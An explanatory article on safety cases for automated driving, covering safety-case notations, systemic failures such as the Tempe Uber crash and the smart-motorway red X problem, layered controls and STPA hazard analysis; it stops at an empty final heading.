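# Safety arguments that controls reduce the risk from growing system complexity

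## Safety cases, controls and system complexity

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of using a system in a particular way and environment is acceptable. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and defence write safety cases, and makers of automated vehicles now do too. The developer usually prepares the case before a major decision, such as whether to put a vehicle on public roads. Someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, safety work in industries such as energy and petrochemicals had largely meant following product design rules, which critics argued gave developers little reason to ask whether the whole system was safe. With a safety case, the system counts as unsafe until its developer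 has argued convincingly that it is safe.

Much of that argument concerns controls, the measures meant to make the system less dangerous. Engineers have established ways of showing that a control helps when a machine's accidents come from broken parts. This is harder to show for automated driving, because a car can do harm when nothing in it has broken, through interactions among its perception, its software, the people around it and the rules of the road.

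### Hazard, risk and control

OPSS, the British product safety regulator, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. The vocabulary of IEC (2013), the international body for electrical standards, defines risk as the combination of how probable the harm is and how severe it would be. A broken-down lorry in the middle lane is a hazard, and how much risk it brings depends on how often cars come upon one and how hard they hit it.

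A control is any measure meant to lower risk, whether a design feature, a procedure, a management practice or a rule. Design-time controls, such as a radar alongside a vehicle's cameras or a lower top speed, are put in place before anyone uses the system. Operation-time controls act while the system is in use, and include a remote operator, a software update after a near miss, or a regulator's power to take a fleet off the road.

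Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. It is never zero for a car, and a safety case only has to show that it is tolerable. Governments and standards bodies, not engineers alone, set the tolerable level on behalf of road users.

### What goes into a safety case

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is whatever the author cites to support it, such as a test report, an analysis or field records. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, usually through smaller claims. An assumption is a statement that the author relies on but deliberately leaves unsupported.

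Safety case authors often draw the argument as a diagram, in one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) began at the University of York in the early 1990s, and a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) now maintains it. In SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a claim is a "goal", drawn as a rectangle. The reasoning step that links a goal to the goals beneath it is a "strategy", drawn as a parallelogram, and a reference to evidence is a "solution", drawn as a circle. Context, assumptions and justifications have their own shapes. Solid arrowheads mark support and hollow ones mark context. The rules forbid loops, so no goal can support itself, directly or through other goals.

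The other notation, Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, is simpler because it has three kinds of box where GSN has six. The argument box is optional when the step is obvious to the intended readers, and context goes into the text of the claim.

Here is a small invented case, in GSN's terms, for a system that keeps a car in its motorway lane while the driver does something else:

- Goal 1: The lane-keeping system is acceptably safe on motorways.
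- Context: The engineers' list of hazards.
- Strategy: Argue that the design eliminates or controls each hazard on the list.
- Assumption: The list contains every credible hazard.
- Goal 2: No single component failure steers the car out of its lane. Solution: a fault tree for that hazard.
- Goal 3: The driver takes over in time when the system reaches its limits. Solution: the results of trials in which drivers had to take the wheel at short notice.

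In CAE, the three goals become claims, the strategy becomes an argument and the solutions become evidence. The assumption either goes into the wording of the top claim or becomes a claim that needs support. In either notation, the diagram records the reasoning but does not show that it is correct, and SCSC warns that using GSN does not make an argument true. The diagram does help a reviewer see which part of the argument to challenge, in this case the assumption.

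### Faults, errors and failures

The fault tree under Goal 2 uses an older model of how systems fail, set out by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A fault is a defect in a component, such as a cracked solder joint in a distance sensor. Once active, the fault produces an error, which is a wrong state inside the system, such as a recorded distance of 80 metres to a car that is 30 metres ahead. If the error affects what the system does, the result is a failure, and the car brakes too late. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* describes this as a chain that continues, since the failure of one part can be a fault for whatever depends on it.

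Engineers trace the links between component faults and system failures from both ends. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they work out how each component could fail and how that would affect the rest of the system. In fault tree analysis, they start with a failure of the whole system and work back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. They can also use the tree to estimate how likely that failure is. For example, if a car loses its steering only when two channels both fail, and each channel fails independently on one trip in ten thousand, the car will lose its steering on one trip in a hundred million.

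A common-cause failure violates that condition because a single event makes both channels fail. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. If both sensors go wrong in the same direction, the difference stays small and the system does not detect the fault.

That document is the vocabulary of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety. The standard covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, including interactions between those systems. Engineers assign each safety requirement one of four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent), and the level determines how much of the standard they have to apply.

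### When every part works

On British smart motorways, a red X above a lane means that the lane is closed and drivers must leave it. *Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving* (Burton, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) compares that rule with the regulations for automated lane-keeping systems, which the British government was then preparing to allow. The regulations did not address such signs and did not require a car to be able to change lanes. A car could therefore continue down a closed lane, towards whatever had caused the closure, even with every sensor, program and road sign working as specified. A fault tree built from component faults would miss this hazard because no component has failed. In the small safety case above, Goals 2 and 3 could both be true, with sound evidence for each, and Goal 1 would still be false because the hazard had never been identified.

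The older vocabulary can technically cover such cases. Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Dependability and its Threats*, count it as a failure when a system meets its specification but the specification inadequately describes the system's function. The methods of analysis are a bigger problem, because they start from a list of parts and the ways they break.

Burton and colleagues define a systemic failure as a failure of the whole system that comes from interactions among its parts, or between the system and its surroundings. Broken parts may contribute but are not enough to cause it. Such failures are a danger of complex systems. A system is complex in this sense if some of its behaviour could not be predicted from knowledge of the parts and their interactions alone. That behaviour is emergent, meaning it arises from interactions and belongs to no single part. One example is stop-start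 traffic on a motorway, where jams seem to form without a cause.

Complexity enters automated driving through perception, software and operations, and a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 illustrates all three. An Uber test car was approaching a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its perception system labelled her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the prediction software discarded her predicted path and started again, an approach that is reasonable after one correction but fails when the label keeps changing. The system identified an unavoidable collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but its designers had made it withhold braking in such cases to avoid false alarms. Operationally, they relied on an attentive safety driver to step in, but the driver was looking at a phone. *Automated driving and safety* (Burton,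 2021) describes the general pattern as automation complacency, in which supervising an automated system is so unstimulating that the supervisor fails to react when it goes wrong.

### Robustness and resilience

Some of these examples do not meet the definition of a complex system. The red X problem could be foreseen without complexity science by comparing two rule books, which is roughly how Burton and colleagues found it. It is much harder to predict how human drivers will behave after watching an automated car drive past a red X, and the two problems call for different controls.

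Robustness is the ability to cope with foreseen events. A car that reads the red X marking a closed lane and moves over is robust against lane closures. Resilience is the ability to stay safe through unforeseen events, if necessary by changing what the system does. A resilient car might slow down and leave wider gaps whenever traffic stopped matching its predictions, whatever the reason, although slowing down on a motorway has its own dangers. Engineers can test robustness against a list of events, but no such list exists for resilience, so the safety case needs other support.

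The car industry's standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses part of the risk from system complexity. It deals with hazards that arise without a fault, either because the specification is incomplete or because the sensors and algorithms do not perform well enough. It covers foreseeable misuse and remote assistance, leaves component faults to ISO 26262, and excludes cyber attacks. Its central idea is the triggering condition, a situation that exposes a weakness in a system with no broken part, such as low sun shining into a camera. Engineers search for triggering conditions and address those they find by redesigning the system or narrowing its operational design domain, the roads, weather and speeds for which they built it. They then argue that the triggering conditions they have not found are rare enough.

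Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, find that last step weak. The standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for "rare enough", and the conditions the search is most likely to miss are complex combinations of surroundings and system state. They also object that the standard covers only technical shortcomings and does not address resilience to unknown triggering conditions. A second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

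### Three kinds of uncertainty

Burton and McDermid distinguish several kinds of uncertainty that complexity creates for engineers. One is specification uncertainty, which includes doubt about what safe behaviour would be in every situation that might reasonably arise, such as what a car should do at a red X when the next lane is full. It also covers doubt about whether the engineers' model of the operating conditions is complete, and disagreement among manufacturers, regulators and the public over how much residual risk to tolerate.

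Technical uncertainty is doubt about how the components will perform. A system may react unpredictably to an event it has never encountered, or respond differently to two nearly identical inputs. Bad weather degrades its sensors. Small inaccuracies can build up between sensing and acting until the car's behaviour changes abruptly for no visible reason.

Assurance uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the safety case's argument is complete and valid. The evidence may be statistically weak, or a step in the reasoning may not hold. An argument can also go out of date. For example, takeover trials from one year may be weak evidence about drivers two years later, who have grown used to the system and trust it more.

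These doubts reinforce one another. If nobody can say what the car should do at a red X, no test of its behaviour there can count as a pass, and the safety case has the same gap. More testing helps with technical uncertainty, but it helps much less with a hazard that is missing from the specification, because the testers work from the same specification.

### What a safety case has to show about a control

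The car in Tempe had two safety controls, but neither was working. The emergency braking, installed before the test programme began, was switched off so that it would not conflict with the functions under test, and the safety driver at the wheel was not watching the road.

The claim that a control was tested is better but still limited. An emergency brake can pass every trial on a track and do nothing in a car whose engineers have disabled it. Volunteers who know that someone is timing them will grab the wheel faster than a driver in the third hour of a dull shift. Buhl and colleagues likewise argue that a safety case has to be about outcomes, and that it is not enough for the design to follow a standard or for the developer to have used the best available tests. One of Adelard's sample claims, "Unit testing is complete", can be a step in a safety argument but not its conclusion.

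A safety case has to show that a particular control reduces a particular risk in a particular system. This means comparing the system with and without the control, including the control's effects on everything else. Suppose a warning system stops nine out of ten dangerous situations from becoming crashes. If nothing else changes, it cuts crashes by 90%. If drivers who trust the warnings look away more, and so get into three times as many dangerous situations, the reduction shrinks to 70%. If they get into ten times as many, there is no reduction. Controls can also add complexity. Burton and colleagues suggest that roadside infrastructure could steer automated cars out of a closed lane together, but they warn that the extra connections bring cyber-security weaknesses, which could make many cars fail in the same way.

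In August 2021 they told regulators that standards could not keep pace with the technology, so regulation should specify what manufacturers have to argue but not how, with more attention to "arguing the effectiveness of controls for reducing risk due to system complexity". Burton had published almost the same sentence, ending in "emerging system complexity", on 15 July 2021, the day the Royal Academy of Engineering released the Safer Complex Systems framework, which both texts draw on. The recommendation does not specify what would make such an argument good. Engineers have proposed tracing controls across technical, management and governance layers, showing that control loops keep the system within safety constraints, using several independent barriers, looking for defeaters (specific reasons to doubt a control) and gathering evidence in operation. Critics reply that added controls and safety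 cases can themselves give false assurance.

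## Arguing across technical, management and governance layers

Simon Burton, John McDermid, Philip Garnett and Rob Weaver argue that a safety case for automated driving has to cover controls at three layers. The task and technical layer is the vehicle, its software and the work people do with them. The management layer is the organisations that design, run and maintain the system. The governance layer is the laws, regulations and standards through which a society decides how much risk to accept. A control in the vehicle usually depends on conditions that only a manager or a regulator can maintain, so on this view vehicle tests alone cannot show that the control will keep working.

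British smart motorways show how evidence from a safety trial can stop applying when the design changes. These roads let traffic use the hard shoulder, and electronic signs lower the speed limit or close a lane when a vehicle breaks down. In a trial on the M42, the hard shoulder had a reduced speed limit, drivers in trouble could find an emergency refuge every 500 metres, and injury accidents fell by half. *Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021) reports that the later roll-out allowed 1.6 kilometres between refuges and the full 70 miles per hour, and that some stretches had no system for detecting stopped vehicles. Accidents on those stretches rose significantly. The M42 results were good evidence about a road with close refuges and slow traffic on the shoulder, but the roll-out changed both conditions.

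The missing control was a rule that anyone who changed the spacing or the speed limit had to redo the safety analysis. That is a management control, and a regulator with the power to require it would have been a governance control. McDermid and colleagues had little information and call part of their diagnosis hypothetical. They conclude that the repeat analysis either never happened or did not work, and they note that the road network had no independent safety regulator.

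### The six elements of the framework

The Safer Complex Systems framework links the causes of complexity to their consequences and then to systemic failures, a sequence modelled on the older chain from fault to error to failure. Design-time controls remove causes or stop them from having consequences. Operation-time controls stop the consequences from becoming failures, or limit the harm if they do. Exacerbating factors make the causes worse or weaken the controls.

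Each of these six elements has a list of factors at each layer. McDermid and colleagues drew up the lists from past accidents, the research literature, a questionnaire and a workshop with 24 invited experts. The table gives some examples in plainer words.

| Element | Governance | Management | Task and technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of complexity | Several legal jurisdictions; fast-changing technology | No single owner; tangled supply chains | Changing surroundings; people and machines sharing decisions |
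| Consequences | Competing objectives; regulation that lags behind | Risk passing to people who do not know they carry it | Sudden changes in behaviour; a gap between what designers intend and what they specify |
| Systemic failures | Unsafe systems in use; weak regulatory control | Nobody accountable; unfairly shared risk | System and operator with different pictures of the world |
| Design-time controls | Standards that set outcomes; legislation | Change management; safety cases | Backup parts of a different design; simulation |
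| Operation-time controls | Monitoring by regulators; safety alerts | Incident analysis; contingency plans | Human oversight; emergency rehearsals |
| Exacerbating factors | No coordinating authority; politicised decisions | Casual labour; lost know-how | Rare events that hit several parts at once |

Steering a ship from an office on land shows how a cause can operate at the governance layer. If the office catches fire, building rules require everyone to leave, which conflicts with a captain's traditional duties. The ship and the office may each comply with their own regulations and still leave nobody in control of the ship.

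Systemic failures were the newest category in the framework in 2021, and the one its creators most expected to revise. One such failure is model mismatch, in which the system's model of the world differs from that of its operators or other systems. When an Airbus A320 landed in bad weather at Warsaw, its logic treated it as still flying and delayed ground braking for about ten seconds. McDermid and colleagues suggest splitting such mismatches into finer types, as hazard analysts already do with component failures. A model may lack necessary information, be out of date, or contradict models used elsewhere.

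Their best example of an operation-time control comes from air traffic control. On 12 December 2014, a computer system that supplied information to controllers managing airspace over England and Wales failed because of a software fault dating from the 1990s. The controllers followed agreed procedures, limited the traffic entering their area and made decisions manually. Departures from London stopped 11 minutes after the failure, and the system came back after 65 minutes. Nobody recorded a safety event in the affected airspace. Design-time controls had missed the fault for years. The fallback worked although nobody had foreseen that particular fault, but it caused delays that lasted into the next day.

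Failures can also move down through the layers. A failure of governance, such as a regulator approving a system it does not understand, acts as a fault in the company's management. The company's failure to manage the risk then acts as a fault at the technical layer. A fault tree for the vehicle would normally start at the technical layer.

### The Tempe crash, layer by layer

The Uber test car in Tempe detected the pedestrian about 5.6 seconds before it hit her, or about 110 metres away at the 45 mph speed limit. It identified an unavoidable collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when only about 24 metres were left.

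The US National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's inattention as the most probable cause. It also listed contributing factors in the company, the state and the road, where the median seemed to include paths for pedestrians. Burton and colleagues sort these findings into layers and argue that failures in the lower layers arose at least partly from failures in the higher ones.

At the technical layer, the path prediction did not carry over what the car had already observed. The test system withheld automatic braking by design, and engineers had switched off the factory-fitted emergency braking. These two decisions left the safety driver, who was looking at a phone, as the only remaining control.

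Management is responsible for keeping a driver attentive through a long, dull shift. Uber's procedures forbade drivers from watching their phones, but the company supervised them ineffectively, had no adequate means of countering automation complacency, and had inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks. McDermid and colleagues add that Uber used non-specialists as safety drivers and rewarded them for not intervening. Those incentives would have disadvantaged drivers who took over often, as the safety argument needed them to.

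At the governance layer, Arizona's Department of Transportation did not oversee the testing effectively. The state wanted to promote automated driving, which had no safety regulations or standards of its own. So no outside body required Uber to show that its drivers were paying attention.

If a safety case covers only the vehicle, the company can assume without evidence that an attentive driver will brake. A layered case makes this a claim about management, which the company has to support with, for example, recordings of drivers at work, limits on shift length and the results of unannounced checks. Uber would have struggled to produce that evidence, and a reviewer could have stopped the tests for that reason.

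This explanation still came after the crash. The investigators had found most of these factors without the framework, and an ordinary software review could have caught the fault that kept restarting the path prediction. One crash is also not enough to determine how much each layer contributed. That would require comparing this test programme with others, including those that had equally weak oversight and no deaths.

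### A red X over a closed lane

Burton and colleagues also use the framework to look ahead. Their analysis of automated lane-keeping covers the surrounding traffic, the emergency services, the road infrastructure and the authorities as well as the car. It yields causes, possible failures and controls for the red X problem. A full safety argument would also need a claim that the control works, evidence for the claim, an assumption and something to monitor. It might run like this:

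- Cause: The lane-keeping rules of 2021 do not cover the red X that smart motorway rules tell drivers to obey.
- Consequence: An automated car may stay in the closed lane. Human drivers who see it may start to ignore the sign, and cars from different makers may behave differently.
- Possible failure: A car hits a stopped vehicle in the closed lane, and it is unclear whether the driver, the carmaker or the road operator is liable.
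- Proposed control: Roadside equipment directs all the automated cars into the same open lane.
- Claim: With this direction, fewer automated cars enter closed lanes than without it, and extra collisions elsewhere do not cancel the gain.
- Evidence: Simulations of merging in heavy traffic, track trials with cars from several makers, and a staged introduction that compares equipped stretches of motorway with similar unequipped ones.
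- Assumption: Every automated car on the road can receive the instruction and carry it out.
- Indicator: The number of automated cars that pass a red X per thousand lane closures, and the share of human drivers who follow them.

The claim is about harm on the road with and without the control, including harm in the other lanes. A control that emptied the closed lane by forcing cars into small gaps might satisfy a narrower claim and still injure more people. The second indicator matters because human drivers could pick up the habit long before anyone is hurt.

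The assumption needs support from the other layers because no carmaker can guarantee that its competitors' cars will obey the roadside equipment. Burton and colleagues therefore pair the control with a design-time one, a lane-keeping specification that covers smart motorways and makes different manufacturers' cars behave consistently. They say that regulations may have to include this specification for it to be effective. Evidence for this part of the argument would be a binding rule and records of its enforcement. The road operator would also need to show that it maintains the equipment and detects failures quickly.

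The same equipment could help an ambulance through by signalling automated cars to move to opposite sides and open a lane between them. But the extra connections also add complexity, and one attack or error could misdirect every car using the equipment's signals.

An example with invented numbers shows why this needs its own analysis. Suppose that 20 automated cars approach each closure, and that a car reading the sign for itself misreads it once in 1,000 closures. On average, one car will enter a closed lane every 50 closures. If the cars' mistakes are independent, all 20 will almost never make one together. Now suppose that the cars instead rely on roadside equipment that gives the wrong instruction once in 100,000 closures. The average number of cars entering a closed lane falls by a factor of 100. But when the equipment fails, all 20 cars enter the closed lane at once, possibly leaving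 the traffic behind them with nowhere to go. An attacker could also choose when to cause a failure, so a failure rate based on accidental breakdowns would be little help in estimating the risk of an attack.

The argument therefore needs a second round, in which the cause is the shared connection and the possible failure is a group of cars responding wrongly to a false or missing instruction. Controls could include authenticating the messages, or having each car check the instruction with its own camera and refuse to enter a lane marked with a red X. The new claim would be that one fault or attack cannot send many cars into a closed lane, with evidence from security tests and from trials in which engineers send false messages. The claim would assume that the cameras do not fail for the same reason as the equipment, and the road operator could monitor how often the two disagree.

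That check could create a new problem, because some cars might follow the equipment while others rely on their cameras and stop. Burton and colleagues call for further iteration but give no rule for when to end it. A sensible rule would be to stop once a control clearly adds less risk than it removes, but applying it requires estimates of both risks.

Another option is to ban automated lane-keeping on smart motorways until cars can obey the signs. A ban needs no roadside connection, so it avoids the second round. But it gives up any safety benefit the system has on those roads, and the car has to hand control back to its driver before reaching them.

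### The 2023 principles and task complexity

Burton and McDermid turned this way of thinking into three principles for a safety argument:

- Developers should analyse the causes of complexity and uncertainty at all three layers, estimate the risk and choose controls.
- They should argue that effective design-time controls at every layer deal with that risk. These have to make the system robust against known sources of technical uncertainty, and resilient to unknown triggering conditions and to emergent behaviour.
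- They should argue that effective operation-time controls at every layer deal with the residual risk. These have to uncover triggering conditions that nobody knew about, improve the estimate of how many remain, and include procedures for changing the system and its safety case.

In the red X example, the first principle calls for someone to compare the two rule books before cars go on sale. The second covers the common specification and the cars' ability to slow down safely when signs and instructions conflict. The third covers counting the cars that pass red Xs and agreeing in advance who acts on the count. The principles require developers to argue that controls are effective, not just list them. They do not define how large an effect is enough or how to measure it.

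The difficulty of the argument depends on the task. Burton and McDermid use the term systematic task complexity for the difficulty of modelling everything relevant to a function and its operating conditions. They judge it by how confidently anyone can specify safe behaviour for the task, how uncertain the technology is, and whether engineers can understand what the system did in a critical situation. They also consider whether suitable test methods exist and whether monitoring can reveal rising risk. A function that reads speed limit signs and warns the driver is fairly simple by this measure. Recognising pedestrians for automated driving in a city is much harder.

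A regulator could require this assessment before approving a system. If the task is too complex for existing standards, the regulator can restrict the function or the roads until the standards apply. It can also accept other measures if the manufacturer shows that they are equally safe, or prohibit the system. Task complexity can therefore count against deployment even when each control looks sound. Burton and McDermid leave the criteria to future research and expect them to support comparisons with well-understood systems, not an absolute score. Until such criteria exist, two assessors could reach different rankings with no agreed way to resolve the difference.

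### Writing complexity into the safety case

Burton and colleagues suggest either considering complexity throughout a safety case's existing claims and evidence or adding separate claims about the causes of systemic failure.

The lane-keeping case in the previous section had a goal that the driver takes over in time when the system reaches its limits. An author who considers complexity throughout would widen that goal to cover drivers who have used the system for two years and have stopped watching the road. An author who prefers separate claims would leave it alone and add a goal such as "Interactions with other traffic do not create an unacceptable risk", with its own evidence. The first approach makes it harder to leave complexity for someone else to deal with, but a reviewer has to search the whole case to see how the author handled it. Separate claims are easier to find and challenge,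 but the original goals may then depend on assumptions that the new ones contradict. Burton and colleagues do not choose between the two, and a case could use both.

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues at the University of York (2026) provide a more detailed template in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. It includes safety case patterns, which are reusable arguments in Goal Structuring Notation with blanks for the details of a particular system. The top goal is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The pattern splits this into one goal for operation inside a defined context and another for operation outside it.

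To define the operating context, developers describe what the system does autonomously, the surroundings in which it does so, and the scenarios it may meet there. SACE calls the description of the surroundings the operational domain model, a more general term for a car's operational design domain. The argument must then show that this model covers in enough detail every feature that could affect safety. An office robot's model might include walls and still be inadequate, because laser sensors can miss a translucent wall.

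The red X would come up at this point, because a model that includes motorway lanes but not the signs that close them omits a feature that affects safety. A reviewer can then challenge the claim of completeness directly. The pattern requires developers to look for missing features but does not identify them. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario on a city street. They advise leaving as few scenarios unidentified as possible and designing the system to be resilient to those that remain unidentified.

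The second half of the argument covers a system that leaves its context while still operating autonomously. A flash flood can put a car outside its permitted conditions without warning. Rain can turn gradually to snow, so that a farm robot designed for rain but not snow cannot detect when it should have stopped. Developers analyse the hazards outside the context and show that the system detects the boundary in time. They also check the handover of control and define a minimum risk strategy, which sets out what the system should do if it is outside its context.

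Showing that the system recognises the boundary takes several kinds of evidence. The system may be approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching from outside or re-entering. In each case, it may react too early or too late, detect a false boundary, miss a real one or rely on an outdated reading. Sometimes it has to use an indirect measurement. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car with a limit on rainfall treats the switch to fast wipers as the boundary. This is acceptable because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the limit.

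Handing control to a person is a common but often weak strategy. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over. A car at 70 mph travels about 1.1 kilometres in that time. If the car first recognises a red X lane-closure sign from 300 metres away, driver takeover cannot be the main control, however alert the driver is. The car needs earlier warning of the closure or a safe way to slow down and change lanes by itself.

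SACE is mainly a method for the technical layer. It covers a single system up to deployment, takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, and leaves legal and ethical questions to other guidance. It considers the system's interactions with others but not the additional problems of several autonomous systems working together, so the roadside control for the red X would need further arguments. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) places SACE within a larger set of York methods. One of them, on social acceptability, uses ethical principles to help decide what should count as acceptably safe in SACE. That connects the technical argument to society's expectations, but it does not show that a company supervises its drivers or that a regulator enforces its rules.

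### What the framework does not measure

McDermid and colleagues say that the Safer Complex Systems framework shows only the highest-level dependencies. It links causes to consequences and consequences to failures, but it does not link each cause to the controls that work against it. They call this first version descriptive, meaning that it helps people describe a system or an accident clearly. They want later versions to predict risk and help engineers choose controls, and eventually to generate parts of a safety case. As a first step, they propose matching controls to causes and finding out where each control is effective. A safety case needs this information, which the framework's lists do not supply.

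In practice the factors serve as guide-words, or prompts for a group of experts. The phrase "risk transference" may lead someone to notice that a lane-keeping system moves risk onto road workers who never agreed to it. The prompts don't indicate how serious a problem is, and some entries are not clearly problems. For example, the list of consequences includes self-stabilising feedback, illustrated by an aircraft engine that keeps delivering the demanded power in a rainstorm, which is desirable behaviour.

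There is little direct evidence that using the framework makes systems safer. In two workshops in 2020, 131 participants from 20 countries tried it and found it broadly helpful. This suggests that people can use it, but does not show that they miss fewer hazards or choose better controls when they do. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that safety methods for complex systems are hard to evaluate directly, because the systems last a long time and generally have few accidents. It would be more practical to give the same design to several teams, some with the guide-words and some without, and compare the hazards they find.

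Burton and McDermid want indicators at every layer that show risk rising before harm occurs. They say that analysts may be able to identify some of these only after something has gone wrong, and that governance indicators in particular need more research.

The framework is therefore better for widening the search for hazards than for supporting a claim that a control works. In the red X example, it leads an analyst from two conflicting rule books to the roadside equipment and then to the danger of a shared failure, but it gives no way to decide between that equipment and a simple ban. Burton and colleagues recommend using the framework alongside methods that model interactions in more detail, such as STPA, which treats accidents as failures of control, and FRAM, which traces how normal variations in work combine. As of 2023, the STPA studies of automated driving that Burton and McDermid knew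 of had examined the technology and its human operators, but not the links between the three layers.

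## Arguing that control loops keep the system within safety constraints

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. A system has safety constraints, such as "the car keeps steering until its driver is ready", and an accident happens when nothing enforces one of them. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* turned this view into a general model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). An engineer who accepts the model has to show who or what enforces each constraint and how that controller determines the system's state.

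The basic unit of the model is a control loop. A controller, which may be a person, a computer or an organisation, sends commands to a process and gets feedback from it. The controller chooses its commands using a process model, its picture of the process's current state. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, gives the example of a spacecraft landing. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, which sets off the touchdown signal while the craft is still in the air. The computer's process model now shows the craft as on the ground, so the computer switches off the thrusters and the craft crashes. The sensor picked up a real vibration and the computer followed its program, so a search for broken parts could easily miss the problem.

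In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson calls these component interaction accidents and argues that more reliable components do nothing to prevent them. She accepts that reliability engineering can make fairly simple electromechanical machines safer. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) still holds that fault trees and similar tools rest on assumptions about accident causes that are no longer complete.

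### Pressure on the constraints

STAMP draws on the work of Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher who argued in 1997 that organisations drift towards accidents under ordinary pressures. Managers try to cut costs, staff try to save effort, and each small saving moves the work closer to the limit of what is safe. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so nobody notices how close the limit is. Eventually a slip that would once have been harmless causes an accident. Burton and McDermid describe Rasmussen's framework as studying variations in behaviour instead of faults, at six levels: government, regulators and associations, the company, its management, its staff and the work itself.

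This matters for a safety case because a control that works on the day of approval will come under the same pressures. Suppose a carmaker's customers complain that the car warns them too often to watch the road. The company makes the warnings slightly less frequent, and a year later does it again. Each change looks harmless, and no component has failed. An argument based on control loops therefore needs feedback that would show someone in the company with the authority to act that the constraint is getting weaker.

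### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis method that goes with STAMP. Engineers have used it on spacecraft, medical devices and cars, and researchers have begun to apply it to frontier AI. It has four steps, which Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sets out as follows:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard in STPA is a state of the whole system, such as a car being too close to the one in front.
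2. Model the control structure. The analysts draw the controllers, the commands each one sends and the feedback each one gets.
3. Identify unsafe control actions. For each command, the analysts work out when it would lead to a hazard.
4. Identify loss scenarios. The analysts look for reasons why a controller might act unsafely, or why a process might not respond properly to a safe command.

The third step has a fixed set of prompts. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, Thomas (2013) lists four ways a control action can be hazardous. The controller may fail to give a command that safety requires, give an unsafe command, give a command too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Analysts usually count commands given in the wrong order as timing errors.

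The fourth step is more open-ended. A process model can be wrong because a sensor gave a false or late reading, or because there was no sensor. The software may also respond badly to a correct reading. Thomas wants a more formal version of this step because newcomers get stuck on it and reviewers need a way to find gaps in the scenarios.

### Handing control back to the driver

Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes*, applied STPA to an automated lane-keeping system. The system's three control actions are setting the car's path, setting its speed, and asking the driver to take over. Monkhouse found 17 unsafe control actions. Four concern the request to the driver, one for each type of error.

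| Type of error | What the car does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Command not given | Makes no request although the lane ahead is closed | The car reaches the obstruction |
| Command given unsafely | Makes a request that the driver does not act on | The car stops in a live lane and another vehicle hits it from behind |
| Wrong timing | Makes the request too late | The car leaves the conditions it can handle before the driver is in control |
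| Wrong duration | Ends the request before the driver can recognise it | The car makes an emergency stop |

The closed-lane hazard is the red X problem again. Monkhouse traced it to a controller that cannot read smart motorway signs and to maps that do not show temporary closures. She required the system's training data to include the signs. This shows that STPA can represent a hazard in which no component has failed. It is weaker evidence that STPA would have discovered the hazard, because John McDermid supervised the thesis and had already co-written the 2021 paper that describes the hazard.

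Handover also depends on a second command, the steering, which the car must not give up too soon. Monkhouse's analysis of that error runs from the unsafe action to a set of requirements:

- Unsafe control action: The car stops steering before the driver is ready to drive.
- Hazard: The driver does not steer, and the car drifts out of its lane.
- Causal scenario: The driver-monitoring system indicates that the driver is attentive, but the driver is not.
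- Constraint: The car keeps steering and holds a safe position in its lane until the driver has been available for a set number of seconds and has acknowledged the request.
- Requirements: Audible and visual warnings give the driver a minimum time to become aware of the situation. Engineers show that the check on attentiveness is robust, including against foreseeable misuse.

The causal scenario has the same form as the spacecraft accident. The car's computer has wrong information about the driver, just as the spacecraft's computer had wrong information about the craft's position. More reliable steering motors would not help here.

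Evidence that the car enforces the constraint has to cover both the software and the driver. Engineers can test the software fairly easily by simulating thousands of handovers, removing the driver's acknowledgement or sign of attention in each, and checking that the car keeps steering. Simulation is much less useful for finding out whether a driver who looks ready actually is. To test that, researchers need to run trials with people who are tired, deep in conversation or wearing sunglasses, and compare the monitoring system's assessment of each person with how well they then drive.

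The trials also have to establish the number of seconds, which Monkhouse leaves as "x". If drivers need around 35 seconds to steady their steering, as in the experiments that Hawkins and colleagues cite, a car that waits for five seconds of attention could meet the constraint as worded and still hand over control too early.

Enforcing the constraint also creates a danger. A driver who has fallen asleep will not acknowledge the request, and the car cannot keep steering indefinitely beyond the conditions it can handle. It has to stop, perhaps in a live lane, which is another of the unsafe outcomes in Monkhouse's analysis. A safety case that presented only the first constraint would omit this danger. STPA makes that omission less likely because analysts check every command for every type of error.

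### From constraints to claims

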